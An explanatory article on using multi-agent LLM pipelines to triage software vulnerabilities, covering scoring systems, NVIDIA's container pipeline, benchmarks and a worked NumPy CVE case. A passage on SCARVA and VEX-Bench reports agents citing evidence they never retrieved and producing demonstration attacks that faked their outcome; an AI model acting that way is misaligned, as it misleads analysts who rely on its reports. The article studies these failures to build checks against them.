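# Multi-agent LLM systems for triaging software vulnerabilities: what they can and cannot do

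## What triaging a vulnerability has to establish

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker can use to do something the program's owner would not permit, such as reading other people's data or taking control of the machine. Security teams and software maintainers learn of more flaws than they can fix at once, so they triage them, deciding for each report whether the vulnerability is real, whether it matters to them, how urgent it is and who should act.

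Since 2024, teams have been handing parts of this work to large language models (LLMs), often as agents. An agent is an LLM that chooses and calls tools in steps to reach a goal. Given the number of a known flaw, for example, it might fetch the public entry, find the name of a vulnerable function there, and search a company's code for that function. A multi-agent system has several agents with separate roles, instructions or tools, and ordinary code or another agent combines their outputs. *LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization* (Ullah, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a review of 23 studies, describes a typical design in which one component gathers evidence, another proposes a score or ranking, and a third checks or merges the result. An agent that does the checking is called a reviewer agent. Designers split the work partly so that analysts can inspect the intermediate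 results, but this adds components that can fail.

### Two streams of work

Some triage starts with an unconfirmed report from outside. A researcher writes to the volunteers who maintain an open-source library, or submits a finding to a bug bounty programme, through which a company pays outsiders for reports of flaws. The report may describe a real vulnerability, an ordinary bug with no security consequence, or, increasingly, a flaw that an AI model made up. The maintainers have the source code and can test it, so they can answer most questions about the report if they have time.

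Other triage starts after a flaw is published. Once the people responsible for a piece of software accept a flaw, they usually obtain a number for it and publish a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) record, the public entry for one known vulnerability. The numbers come from CVE Numbering Authorities, many of which are vendors numbering flaws in their own products. Scanning tools compare the published records with the software an organisation runs and raise a finding for every match. The security team that gets these findings usually did not write the software and may not have its source code. It can mostly assume that the flaw exists somewhere, but it has to work out whether the flaw matters on its own machines.

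The right response to a flaw can therefore differ from one party to another. CERT/CC's *What is SSVC?*, a guide from the vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, gives the example of a developer whose product imports a vulnerable library but never uses the vulnerable part. The developer is probably not at risk and can wait, while the library's author wants to release a patch quickly. CERT/CC distinguishes between suppliers, who distribute software and its patches, deployers, who apply the patches, and coordinators, who take in reports and decide whether the parties need help. One organisation can have all three roles.

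Most of the evidence comes from a handful of shared sources:

- The NVD, the US National Vulnerability Database, adds severity scores and lists of affected products to CVE records. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs it and calls this work enrichment.
- CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, is a severity score from 0 to 10. Version 3.1 computes it from eight base metrics, such as the privileges an attacker needs.
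- EPSS, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, is a statistical model's daily estimate of the probability that attackers will exploit a given CVE in the next 30 days.
- KEV, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, is a list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, keeps it.
- SSVC, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, is a decision tree. An analyst answers questions about exploitation, automation, impact and mission, and in CISA's version the answers lead to one of four decisions: Track, Track*, Attend or Act.
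- An SBOM, or software bill of materials, is the list of components and versions inside a product.
- A VEX statement (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) is a standard declaration of whether a given CVE affects a product, and why. The supplier normally writes it.

The questions come in the same order in both streams, but the evidence for them differs.

| Question | New report to a maintainer or bounty programme | Published CVE that a scanner matched |
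|---|---|---|
| Is it real? | Reproduction: triggering the flaw in a test environment | CVE record, supplier's advisory, a check that the match is right |
| Is it a security flaw? | Source code; the project's policy on which attackers it defends against | Supplier's advisory; the CVE record, with caution |
| Does it affect this version and configuration? | Code history; tests against older releases | SBOM, VEX statement, system settings, source code if available |
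| How severe is it? | A CVSS score that the maintainer works out | CVSS score from the numbering authority or the NVD |
| How likely is exploitation? | Whether the report or working attack code is already public; EPSS covers only published CVEs | EPSS, KEV, public attack code |
| How urgent is it here? | SSVC tree for suppliers; how widely people use the software | SSVC tree for deployers; inventory of systems, their exposure and purpose |
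| Who acts? | Author of the faulty component, sometimes with a coordinator | Owner of the system; the supplier, if there is no patch |

A CVE number does not settle the first two questions. The Linux kernel team assigns numbers on the principle that "any bug could be a security bug", and jericho.blog (2026) notes that the team's policy accepts that some of its CVEs will turn out not to be vulnerabilities. The team was the third-largest publisher of CVEs in 2025. Scanner matches can also be wrong. Linux distributions often fix an old version of a package without changing its main version number, so a scanner that checks only that number will report a flaw that is no longer there.

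The two streams differ most in practice on the third question. An SBOM can show that a vulnerable library is present, but not that the flaw is exploitable, meaning that a realistic attacker could use it in this product and configuration. Somebody has to find out whether the product calls the vulnerable function, whether the risky option is switched on, and whether an attacker's input can reach that function. A good VEX statement answers this for the supplier's standard product, but it cannot cover changes a customer made after installing it.

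### One flaw, several scores

The scores in the table measure different things, so they can differ widely for the same flaw. Take a flaw that an attacker can exploit over the network, without special conditions, privileges or any action by a user, and that completely compromises the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the vulnerable system. CVSS 3.1 computes one part of the score for impact and another for ease of attack. The impact part is 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³), or 5.87. The ease-of-attack part is 8.22 × 0.85 (network access) × 0.77 (low complexity) × 0.85 (no privileges) × 0.85 (no user interaction), or 3.89. The sum is 9.76, which the standard rounds up to the next tenth, so the flaw scores 9.8.

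If the attacker must first have an ordinary user account and nothing else changes, the weight for privileges drops from 0.85 to 0.62, the ease-of-attack part falls to 2.84, and the score comes out at 8.8. Neither score reflects whether attackers use the flaw or whether the reader runs the product.

EPSS estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a vulnerability, and KEV lists vulnerabilities they have already exploited. *Prompting the Priorities* (Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues, 2025) reports that EPSS draws on more than a thousand data points, including social media activity and the development of attack tools, and that attackers ever exploit 2 to 7% of vulnerabilities. Attackers may still be exploiting a flaw that is missing from KEV without CISA's knowledge. Both sources give every reader the same information, so a hospital and a leisure centre looking up one CVE will find the same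 probability and the same listing.

SSVC takes the local situation into account, so some of its inputs cannot come from a database. CISA's Vulnrichment dataset gives SSVC answers on exploitation, automation and technical impact for tens of thousands of CVEs. It omits the mission answer, which depends on the organisation. To test models on the whole SSVC decision tree, Al Haddad and colleagues had to invent three organisations (a power plant, a supermarket and a leisure centre) and supply the mission value for each.

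The tree's outcomes also partly determine who acts. In CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)*, Track means no action for now and a fix within the standard update timeline, and Track* adds closer monitoring. Attend requires supervisors' attention and a fix sooner than the standard timeline. Act also involves the organisation's leadership, and the fix should come as soon as possible.

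In June 2026, CISA (2026) ordered US federal agencies to patch by deadlines that depend on a similar set of four questions: whether the system is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is in KEV, whether attackers can automate the attack from start to finish, and whether they gain partial or total control. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists the outcome for all sixteen combinations of answers. To apply it to the two flaws above, we assume that both give total control, and that attackers can automate attacks on the 9.8 flaw but not the 8.8 one, because for the latter they have to obtain each account by hand.

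| Situation | Flaw scoring 9.8 | Flaw scoring 8.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Not in KEV, system not exposed | 60 days | Next scheduled major upgrade |
| Not in KEV, system exposed | 3 days | 14 days |
| In KEV, system not exposed | 3 days and a forensic check | 14 days |
| In KEV, system exposed | 3 days and a forensic check | 3 days and a forensic check |

The forensic check is a search for signs that an attacker has already broken in. The 9.8 flaw can wait two months on an internal machine when there is no known exploitation, while the 8.8 flaw on an exposed system needs a fix in three days once it enters KEV. An analyst ranking by CVSS score would put them in the wrong order. Three of the four facts concern the flaw, and anyone can look them up or estimate them. The fourth, exposure, depends on the particular machine, so a triage system without access to a reliable inventory can only guess at it,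 and a wrong guess in this example would change the deadline from three days to sixty.

The deadlines also change with the facts. According to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, taking a system off the internet can lengthen the time allowed. A new KEV listing can shorten it overnight, so somebody or something has to revisit old triage decisions. The time allowed can be very short. On a Tuesday in October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported that CISA had given federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited flaws in PHP, the programming language behind many websites. The extent of successful attacks was still unclear. The rules now reach beyond the agencies. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that authorises cloud services for US government use, requires matching rules by 7 December 2026.

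### More records, fewer of them scored

All of this would be manageable at a few dozen flaws a day, but in 2026 about 300 a day have been recorded. The year's total had passed 100,000 by 18 November, according to Abdullahi's *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (2026), though counts vary slightly by source. CVE.ICU, a site that tallies the records, had 97,664 for the year on 14 November, against 48,150 for the whole of 2025, according to *100.000 CVEs* (2026), an article on the German technology site KIberblick.

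FIRST, the association of incident response teams that maintains CVSS and EPSS, initially predicted around 60,000 CVEs for 2026, though Computer Weekly also quoted its estimate of a 10% chance of more than 118,000. By June the forecast had risen to 66,000, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026). The article describes people as the bottleneck because AI tools can find more flaws than analysts can verify and patch.

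AI-assisted searching is one cause of the growth. *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026), a post from APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, also attributes it to numbering authorities working through old backlogs, more advisories published by projects on GitHub, and more software. APNIC adds that more vulnerabilities need not mean more risk. Many of the new records describe old flaws in code that few people had looked at before. The triage team still has to clear each record that matches its software, whatever the risk turns out to be.

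NIST used to do some of this work through the NVD, where it aimed to analyse every CVE, but it has given up that goal. NIST (2026) explained in April that submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and that in the first three months of 2026 they were nearly a third higher than in the same period of 2025. NIST enriched nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and still fell behind. Even at that pace, it would cover well under half of the records published so far in 2026.

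Since 15 April 2026, NIST has given priority to three groups of flaws: those in KEV, those in software that federal agencies use, and those in software that a US executive order defines as critical (SecurityWeek, 2026). Every other CVE still gets an entry in the database, but it is labelled "lowest priority" and has no date for enrichment. NIST has also moved the backlog of unenriched records published before March 2026, which never included flaws in KEV, into a "Not Scheduled" category. NIST concedes that its criteria may miss some high-impact flaws, and users can email NIST to ask it to enrich a particular record.

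NIST also no longer routinely adds its own severity score when the numbering authority has already supplied one. If that authority is the vendor of the faulty product, the only published score may now be the vendor's rating of its own flaw. If the authority supplied no score and the flaw falls outside the three groups, there may be no official score. NIST re-examines a modified record only when it knows that the change materially affects its analysis, so some older entries will go out of date.

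Missing product lists may do more harm than missing scores. A scanner that relies on the NVD's list of affected products has nothing to match against when the list is empty, so the team never sees a finding to triage. This gap is a good part of the case for agents that read advisories and source code directly. It also makes those agents harder to test, because fewer new records have an independent human analysis to compare with their output. In August, NIST asked the public how it should modernise the database (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*).

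### How to tell whether a triage system is any good

Developers usually report a triage system's performance as percentages, and the same system can look excellent or poor depending on which percentage they choose. Precision is the share of flagged cases that should have been flagged. Recall is the share of cases that should be flagged that the system does flag. The base rate is the share of all cases that should be flagged, and it has a large effect on precision.

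Take 1,000 CVEs, of which attackers exploit 50, a base rate of 5%. A test catches 90% of the exploited ones and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It finds 45 of the 50, so its recall is 90%. It also raises 95 false alarms among the other 950. An analyst who opens all 140 flagged cases finds that 45 deserve the attention, a precision of 32%. The calculation in general form is:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

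The same test produces quite different results at other base rates, including the two ends of the range that Al Haddad and colleagues give.

| Exploited CVEs per 1,000 | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 98 | 16% |
| 50 | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 70 | 63 | 93 | 40% |
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% |

The last row matters because researchers often build test sets with equal numbers of exploited and unexploited flaws. A system with 90% precision on such a set can have 32% precision in daily use. Overall accuracy, by contrast, can make a system look worse than it is. The test in the example is right on 900 of the 1,000 CVEs, while a program that never flags anything is right on 950 but finds no exploited flaws.

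Many evaluations lack answers known to be correct, so they report agreement, the share of cases in which the system's decision matches the recorded human decision. But the human decisions may be wrong. Suppose analysts sorted 1,000 findings into "fix" and "ignore" and got 950 right. A system that agrees with them 90% of the time could be right on anywhere from 850 to 950 findings, depending on how many of its disagreements fall on the analysts' mistakes. A system that was always right would reach only 95% agreement, less than the 100% reached by a system that copied every analyst decision, including the mistakes.

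## How a pipeline of agents gathers evidence

NVIDIA has described its triage pipeline in enough detail to follow one alert from start to finish. The pipeline handles published CVEs that a scanner has matched to a container, which bundles an application with the libraries and settings it needs to run. ZeMicheal, Chen and colleagues presented it at a conference in October 2024 in *LLM agents for vulnerability identification and verification of CVEs*. The models they used are now old, but NVIDIA's current version still follows a similar order.

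### From alert to verdict

The pipeline starts when a scanner reports a list of CVEs for a container. For each CVE it runs four stages:

1. An LLM takes the CVE's description and current threat intelligence and writes a checklist of things to verify in this container.
2. An agent works through the checklist with a set of tools.
3. Another LLM condenses the agent's findings into a paragraph and adds reasoning about whether an attacker could exploit the flaw.
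4. A further LLM turns that paragraph into one of eleven labels: "vulnerable", or one of ten reasons, taken from the VEX format, why the flaw is not exploitable here.

An early version, according to NVIDIA, used four Llama 3 models, three of them fine-tuned for their stage.

The agent follows a pattern called ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting". It writes down what it needs to know, calls a tool, takes in the result, and repeats this until it can answer the checklist item. It has five tools:

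- web search
- SBOM lookup, which returns the installed version of a named package
- code search, which finds passages of source code that resemble the query
- documentation search, which does the same for the developers' documents
- version comparison

The code search finds text that looks related to a question. It does not trace which function calls which, so it gives only weak evidence about whether an attacker's input can reach the faulty code. ZeMicheal and colleagues left tracing execution paths to future work.

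Version comparison became a tool because the models kept getting it wrong. Each part of a version number is a whole number, so 1.9.1 comes before 1.10, because 9 is less than 10. Reading them as decimals reverses the order. A model that makes this mistake can mark a vulnerable package as safe or flag a fixed one. A few lines of ordinary code can split each version at the dots and compare the parts from left to right, giving the correct result every time.

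### The NumPy alert

The paper's worked example is CVE-2021-41496, a flaw in NumPy, the standard Python library for numerical arrays. The CVE description refers to a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of the memory it has set aside. An attacker could use it to crash a program with a carefully constructed array. The description lists versions before 1.19 as affected.

From this, the LLM wrote a four-item checklist for finding out which version of NumPy the container had, whether the application's code copied data into buffers without checking the size, whether the application processed untrusted input, and whether it had protections such as input validation.

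The agent reached its answer with two tool calls. The first, an SBOM lookup, returned NumPy 1.22.2. The agent immediately concluded that this version was not vulnerable, then called the version comparison tool to confirm. The tool returned "False", and the agent's final answer was that NumPy 1.22.2 was outside the vulnerable range.

The verdict is right, but the agent probably made a mistake in reaching it. It passed three values to the comparison tool: 1.22.2, 1.19 and 1.22. The paper does not explain them, but they look like the installed version followed by the two ends of a range. If so, the agent checked whether 1.22.2 lies between 1.19 and 1.22, although the description covers everything before 1.19. Version 1.22.2 is outside both ranges, so the answer is the same. But the agent's check would also have returned "False" for NumPy 1.18, which is in the published range, and the pipeline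 would have cleared a vulnerable container.

The checklist also has a weakness, which would have mattered if the installed version had been old enough to have the flaw. The flaw is in f2py, the part of NumPy that connects Python to Fortran code, so the most useful check is whether the application uses f2py. None of the four items covers this. The second item would have had the agent look for careless copying in the application's own code, but the careless copying is inside NumPy.

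### A correct comparison with the wrong range

Even if the agent had passed the published range correctly, it would have been relying on a mistake in the CVE record. MITRE's official record, *CVE-2021-41496* (2021), gives "NumPy < 1.19" only in its free-text description, and its product and version fields contain "n/a". The flaw was still in NumPy's code when MITRE published the record on 17 December 2021.

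Three days later Warren Weckesser (2021) wrote the fix, which the Linux distribution openSUSE stores as *File CVE-2021-41496-bufovrflw-fortranobject-DoS.patch of Package python-numpy.26461*. The old code wrote every dimension of the rejected array into one text buffer for an error message, so a long enough list could run past the end of the buffer. The new code reports only the first negative dimension. NumPy's *1.22.0-changelog.rst* lists this change under version 1.22.0. NumPy 1.21.5 therefore still had the flaw, although it is well outside the published range.

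If the container had held NumPy 1.21.5, the SBOM lookup would have returned the right version, and the comparison tool would have correctly found that 1.21.5 is not below 1.19. The pipeline would then have written a clear summary and attached a standard VEX label to a wrong verdict, even though no step had failed.

An agent could have found the right range, but not by searching for the CVE number. The patch's title, "Simplify creation of an exception message", doesn't mention security. But the CVE record links to issue 19000 on NumPy's tracker, the patch note names that issue as the one it closes, and the changelog lists the patch's title under 1.22.0. Connecting these records takes several steps through free text, which is a reasonable job for an agent with web search.

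A fixed package can also look vulnerable from its version number. Ubuntu's *CVE-2021-41496* (2021) lists version 1.17.4-5ubuntu3.1 as a fixed package for Ubuntu 20.04. Distributions add fixes like this one to old releases, so a tool that compares only 1.17.4 with 1.19 or 1.22.0 will still flag the package.

Little was at stake in this case, since the flaw has a CVSS score of 5.5 and NumPy's developers do not regard it as a vulnerability. According to a note in the CVE record, their reason is that only a user who already has privileges, or NumPy itself, can create the negative dimensions. ZeMicheal and colleagues quote the description without that note, and no checklist item addresses it.

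### What NVIDIA tested

ZeMicheal and colleagues tested the stages separately and then the whole pipeline. They scored a sample of checklists by hand on five criteria, including whether the agent could carry out each item with its tools. GPT-4 and Llama 3 gave similar scores, with more than 75% agreement on average. With these models as judges, checklists scored higher when the prompt contained examples.

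They also generated 18 checklists for each of six vulnerabilities, and got between 6 and 14 distinct ones per vulnerability. The differences were mostly in wording. On a measure of text overlap that runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common), the two most different checklists for a vulnerability were between 0.14 and 0.46 apart. The two largest values arose because some runs produced an extra item. Better examples in the prompt reduced one from 0.46 to 0.17, but the other only from 0.44 to 0.38. The researchers did not test whether the variation changed any verdicts, though an extra item could find a problem that the other checklists miss.

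The next test used 45 artificial CVE cases with known answers, made from two containers by inserting CVEs into the scanner's report and altering package versions by hand. The larger models, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, were significantly better at telling real matches from false ones than Llama 3 8B, which often failed to call the comparison tool or parse the versions. The test measures how well an agent applies a version range, but it would not expose a wrong range like NumPy's if the correct answers were based on the same published ranges, as the design suggests.

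The test on real alerts used one container and 35 CVEs, with 96 checklist items that the container's owners answered by hand. Answers from Llama 3 70B, the best model, had an average text similarity of 72% to the owners' answers. The researchers also measured groundedness, the degree to which the retrieved documents support the agent's answer, and the best model averaged about 71%. They say this figure is low because the agent searched the web when the code and documentation did not contain the answer.

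The pipeline's final verdicts matched the analysts' on whether a CVE was exploitable in 75.7% of cases, and on the exact label in 54.0%. When it labelled a CVE vulnerable, the analysts agreed 92.9% of the time. ZeMicheal and colleagues emphasise the last figure because analysts can start with the flagged CVEs and expect few false alarms.

The two agreement figures cannot come from 35 cases, but they match 28 and 20 out of 37. If there were 37 cases, the pipeline got nine verdicts wrong. A precision of 92.9% means the analysts agreed with 13 of 14 flagged CVEs, or 26 of 28, so one or two of the nine errors were false alarms. In the other seven or eight, the pipeline cleared a CVE that the analysts considered exploitable.

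A test of this size can show that the stages work together and that a small model fails at basic tool use, but it can't measure accuracy precisely. With 28 of 37 cases correct, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 87%, and that doesn't account for all the cases coming from one container. The human labels are also uncertain, because the researchers saw frequent disagreements among the analysts.

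### The same task with 2026 models

*VEX-Bench* (Shi, Tsien and colleagues, 2026) tests newer agents on much the same task. An agent receives a complete open-source project and the number of a CVE in one of its libraries, and has to find everything else itself. It must decide whether the CVE affects the project and, if not, choose one of four reasons. The benchmark has 75 cases in Java, Go and Python, and the median project has about 273,000 lines of code. Five annotators labelled the cases by hand, at roughly half an hour per case.

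Only 22 of the 75 alerts were real problems. In 38 cases the project never ran the vulnerable code. Always answering "not affected" would be right 71% of the time, so F1 on the affected cases, which combines precision and recall, is a more useful score than accuracy. The two best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, scored 81.6% and 79.9%.

These similar scores come from different mixes of errors. Averaged over three runs, GPT-5.5 found 16 of the 22 affected projects, with about two false alarms, while Claude Opus 4.6 found about 19, with about six false alarms. A team that fears missing a flaw would prefer Claude Opus 4.6's result, though a team short of analysts might prefer GPT-5.5's.

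Only GPT-5.5 scored above 70% on the reasons, measured by macro-F1, which gives rare categories the same weight as common ones. The reason matters in practice because, if a configuration setting is the only protection, somebody has to make sure that the setting doesn't change. Disagreement among the human annotators limits what any score here can mean. When the five annotators first labelled the same 15 cases, their Fleiss' kappa was 0.667, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

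Results on C and C++ projects are worse. *SCARVA* (Barsch, Nogueira and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 54 cases, including projects whose libraries had no known vulnerability. Agents working alone reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on each class) of 0.56 to 0.67. On the projects with no known vulnerability, most of these agents hedged or reported a flaw that did not exist. Barsch and colleagues suspect that the models' training rewards finding bugs, whereas this job often ends with the conclusion that there is no problem.

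NVIDIA has also rebuilt its own system. NVIDIA's *Vulnerability Analysis for Container Security*, the public blueprint in its April 2026 form, has four agents. One researches the vulnerability in public sources, another examines the container, a third judges exploitability, and the last assigns the VEX label. Three changes address weaknesses of the 2024 design:

- The agents inspect the container's actual files and treat them as the ground truth, where the 2024 agent relied on an SBOM that might be incomplete.
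- Ordinary code first checks whether the package is present, compares versions and looks for patches that a Linux distribution has added to an old release. If the CVE clearly does not apply, the analysis stops there. An LLM traces reachability and data flow only in ambiguous cases.
- An incomplete analysis now gets the status "unknown", with the justification "uncertain".

The blueprint also has a relaxed mode, which favors labels such as "code not reachable" over "vulnerable" in doubtful cases. A team that turns it on accepts more missed flaws in return for fewer alerts. NVIDIA tells users to have an analyst vet all output.

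### Collectors and the shared record

Most of this can be described without reference to NVIDIA. A pipeline needs collectors, which are agents or ordinary programs that fetch evidence, for four kinds of source:

- public records, such as CVE records, advisories, KEV and EPSS
- the source code or installed files
- an inventory of the organisation's own systems, with their owners and exposure
- the results of tests, when somebody or something has tried to trigger the flaw, as the agents in *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025) do for published CVEs

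The collectors then need a common place to put what they find. If each agent passes only a summary to the next, a guess by the first agent looks like a fact by the time it reaches the last. The remedy is a shared record that stores each fact with its source, the date of retrieval, and the method. A few entries for the NumPy alert could look like this:

| Fact | Source | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Container has NumPy 1.22.2 | SBOM | Lookup by code |
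| NumPy's developers dispute the flaw | CVE record, "disputed" tag | Lookup by code |
| Flaw affects versions before 1.19 | CVE record, description | LLM reading free text |
| Fix first appeared in 1.22.0 | Patch and changelog | LLM linking two documents |

The last two facts contradict each other, and a reader can see this because the record lists both. A one-paragraph LLM summary might have mentioned only one. The entries are dated because a CVE record can change after the verdict. If it does, code can use the dates to find and reopen every verdict that relied on the old version.

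A pipeline cannot rely on an agent's own account of its sources. Agents in the VEX-Bench tests wrote a reasoning trace with each verdict, listing the code they said they had inspected, but nothing verified these claims. Barsch and colleagues found agents citing external evidence that they had never retrieved. Others drifted to a newer version of the software that was already fixed, or produced a demonstration attack that faked the outcome.

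The SCARVA system logs every tool call, file access and web request while the analysing agent works. The agent submits a verdict with a list of claims, and separate judge agents check each claim against the log. If a claim rests on an advisory that the agent never opened, the judges can see that from the log. Claude Opus 5.5, the best judge, agreed with human annotators on 94% of these checks. The log shows only that the agent retrieved a document, so the judges still have to decide whether the document supports the claim, and the document itself may be wrong.

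### When sources disagree

The NumPy flaw is a useful case because many public sources cover it. NVIDIA's current blueprint could retrieve entries such as *CVE-2021-41496* from OSV, an open database of flaws in open-source software. CIRCL, Luxembourg's incident response centre, keeps a copy of GitHub's advisory, *GHSA-f7c7-j99h-c22f*. The security company Snyk has an entry in its own database, *Buffer Overflow Affecting numpy package, versions [,1.22.0)* (2021), and the Linux distribution Debian tracks the flaw in its packages under *CVE-2021-41496*.

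| Source | Versions affected | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE | Before 1.19 | Description in the CVE record |
| CIRCL, copying GitHub | Before 1.19 | Advisory with the same description |
| OSV | Before 1.19.0 | Automatic conversion of the CVE record |
| Snyk | Before 1.22.0 | Snyk's own entry |
| NumPy | Before 1.22.0 | Release that contains the fix |
| Ubuntu | Ubuntu's unpatched builds, including 1.21.5 | Ubuntu's own packages |
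| Debian | Every packaged version, up to 2.3.5 | No fixed version entered |

Here, a majority vote among the three largest public databases (MITRE, GitHub and OSV) would settle on 1.19, which is wrong. OSV converts MITRE's CVE record automatically, and GitHub's advisory opens with the same text. GitHub had marked its advisory as reviewed, but the review did not catch the error. A pipeline that stores where each fact came from can count such copies as one source.

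Using the widest range of affected versions, to be safe, also fails. Debian lists NumPy 2.3.5 as vulnerable, years after the fix, even though its notes link to the change that fixed the flaw. It rates the urgency as "unimportant", which is presumably why nobody has updated the entry. A pipeline that always used the most pessimistic source would raise this alert on every Debian machine with NumPy until the entry was corrected.

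A better rule is to prefer the source closest to the software. For NumPy downloaded from the project itself, that is the code change and the release that contains it. For Ubuntu's package, it is Ubuntu's own statement, because the upstream version number no longer matches the code inside. If the closest source is missing and the others conflict, the pipeline should not clear the alert automatically. It can look for the fixing change or pass the conflict to an analyst with both accounts attached. This takes some time, but less than giving every alert the same scrutiny.

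The early exit in NVIDIA's blueprint makes the rule more important. If the research agent takes the version range from OSV, the code compares NumPy 1.21.5 with 1.19.0 and stops before running the LLM that might have noticed the problem in the patch. A stricter design would let the early exit clear an alert only when independent sources agree on the range.

Sources can give the same flaw different severity scores because they assume different attacks. Snyk scores the NumPy flaw at 3.7, assuming an attack over the network that is hard to carry out and does limited damage to availability. The NVD scores it at 5.5, assuming a local attacker with an ordinary account, an easy attack and a full loss of service. The average, 4.6, would correspond to neither attack, so the pipeline should keep both scores with their assumptions and check which attack is possible on the machine at hand.

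### Ordinary code and language models

Ordinary code should do the jobs that have one right answer, because it needs very little compute to do them. It should parse structured fields, compare versions, and apply thresholds and other fixed rules, such as sending every CVE in KEV to an analyst. It should also remove duplicates. In the NumPy alert, GitHub's advisory and the CVE record describe the same flaw under different numbers, but the advisory lists the CVE number as an alias, so a program can merge them reliably.

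LLMs are useful where the evidence is text or source code written for people. MITRE's record gives the affected versions only in a sentence, so a program that reads only the version field gets "n/a". Other cases require reading an application's settings. Barsch and colleagues give the example of MongoDB, a database that includes a version of the compression library Brotli with a known flaw, CVE-2020-36846. A version check flags it, and the vulnerable code is reachable in principle. But MongoDB's default list of compressors for network messages contains only snappy, zstd and zlib, so an attacker cannot send data to Brotli unless an administrator has added Brotli to the list. An LLM can find and interpret that setting without a rule written for MongoDB in advance.

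A version check can settle many findings, and cost is another reason not to run the agents on those. Shi and colleagues paid about $0.60 per case with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.08 with GPT-5.5. At those prices, a thousand scanner findings would cost between $600 and $1,100, still far less than the analysts' time would cost.

Errors often enter when a model passes values to code. In the NumPy example, NVIDIA's comparison tool worked correctly, and the mistake was probably in the range the agent gave it. Code can guard against this by accepting only ranges that are already in the shared record with a source. Such a check would have rejected the agent's call, because no source gave 1.19 to 1.22 as the affected range.

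### Adding the organisation's own data

The MongoDB verdict holds only for the default settings. Public records do not show whether an administrator has changed them or who owns the server, so some 2026 systems combine public records with private data. *Design and Evaluation of a Context-Aware Orchestration Framework for Vulnerability Prioritization* (Meulien, 2026), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, describes one built with the Dutch bank ABN AMRO.

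In this design, code rather than the LLM chooses which records to fetch. An analyst asks, for example, which servers a CVE affects and who has to fix them. The code looks up the CVE, finds the servers linked to it in the bank's asset inventory, and uses each server's identifier to fetch its compliance record. It then discards the fields the task does not need and passes the rest to the LLM, which writes the explanation. If an owner or a compliance score is missing, the LLM has instructions to say so rather than guess. The system does not apply patches or change settings.

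This arrangement limits both what the model can make up and what it can leak. Meulien ran the model, Claude Opus 4.6, offline inside the bank and gave it only the selected fields. NVIDIA's blueprint addresses a similar concern by separating web research on a container from analysis of its files, and users can skip the web research for private containers.

Meulien compared the fixed workflow with an agent that had the same data and tools but chose its own steps. The test had 14 questions about five CVEs and six servers, and scored each answer on the servers, owners and supporting details it named. The fixed workflow scored 98.4% and the agent scored 90.0%. The gap was widest on questions that required several linked lookups.

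That gap is much weaker evidence than it looks, because both designs scored 100% until Meulien injected random errors. Meulien chose the error rates and set them higher for the agent that plans its own steps. Its chance of skipping a lookup, for example, was 22%, against 6% for the fixed workflow. Meulien describes the rates as modelling assumptions and argues that such an agent has more opportunities to go wrong. That is plausible, but the gap mostly reflects those assumptions. The thesis's estimate that review would cost $365,000 a year with the agent and $29,200 with the workflow likewise depends on assumed review rates of 5% and 0.4%.

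The thesis shows that a bank can join these records in code and give an LLM a small, traceable set of facts to explain. The quality of those facts depends on the inventory. In Meulien's data, each server's entry already lists the CVEs that affect it, and the workflow relies on that list without checking it. If a scanner filled in the list using the published version range for the NumPy CVE, it would omit that CVE for a server running version 1.21.5, and the workflow would leave that server out every time.

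## Tests of single judgements: severity, likelihood of exploitation and urgency

A pipeline makes several judgements before reaching a verdict, and a wrong verdict does not show which judgement was wrong. Many researchers therefore test one judgement at a time. They give a model the material on a CVE and ask a question with a fixed set of answers, such as whether an attacker needs an account on the machine. They then compare the model's answer with a label, which is the answer that an analyst or agency has recorded.

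Ullah and colleagues found in their review that this research is uneven. Nine of the 23 studies cover severity and related classifications, and these report the best results. Results are weaker for forecasting which flaws attackers will use and for deciding what to fix first. One likely reason is that the description of a flaw contains much of the information needed to judge its severity, but little about what attackers will do next month and nothing about the reader's organisation.

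### Predicting CVSS metrics

In *Agentic VM*, Arifin, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) describe AgenticVM, a multi-agent triage system that fills in missing CVSS metrics. It predicts them with BERT-small, a compact language model that classifies text rather than generating it as an LLM does. They trained the model on 135,905 CVE records and tested it on 16,989 others. On average, it chose the right value for 89.3% of the metrics.

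Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2025), in *From Description to Score*, gave the same task to six general-purpose LLMs. Each model received the descriptions of more than 31,000 CVEs, with two worked examples in the prompt. GPT-5 did best, with 79.0%. The last column of the table shows how often the most common answer was correct in that test.

| Metric | BERT-small in AgenticVM | GPT-5 | Most common answer |
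|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | 93% | 88% | 73% |
| Attack complexity | 94% | 85% | 84% |
| Privileges required | 83% | 72% | 50% |
| User interaction | 93% | 89% | 63% |
| Scope | 93% | 77% | 68% |
| Confidentiality impact | 86% | 76% | 45% |
| Integrity impact | 86% | 78% | 37% |
| Availability impact | 87% | 68% | 40% |
| Average | 89.3% | 79.0% | 57.4% |

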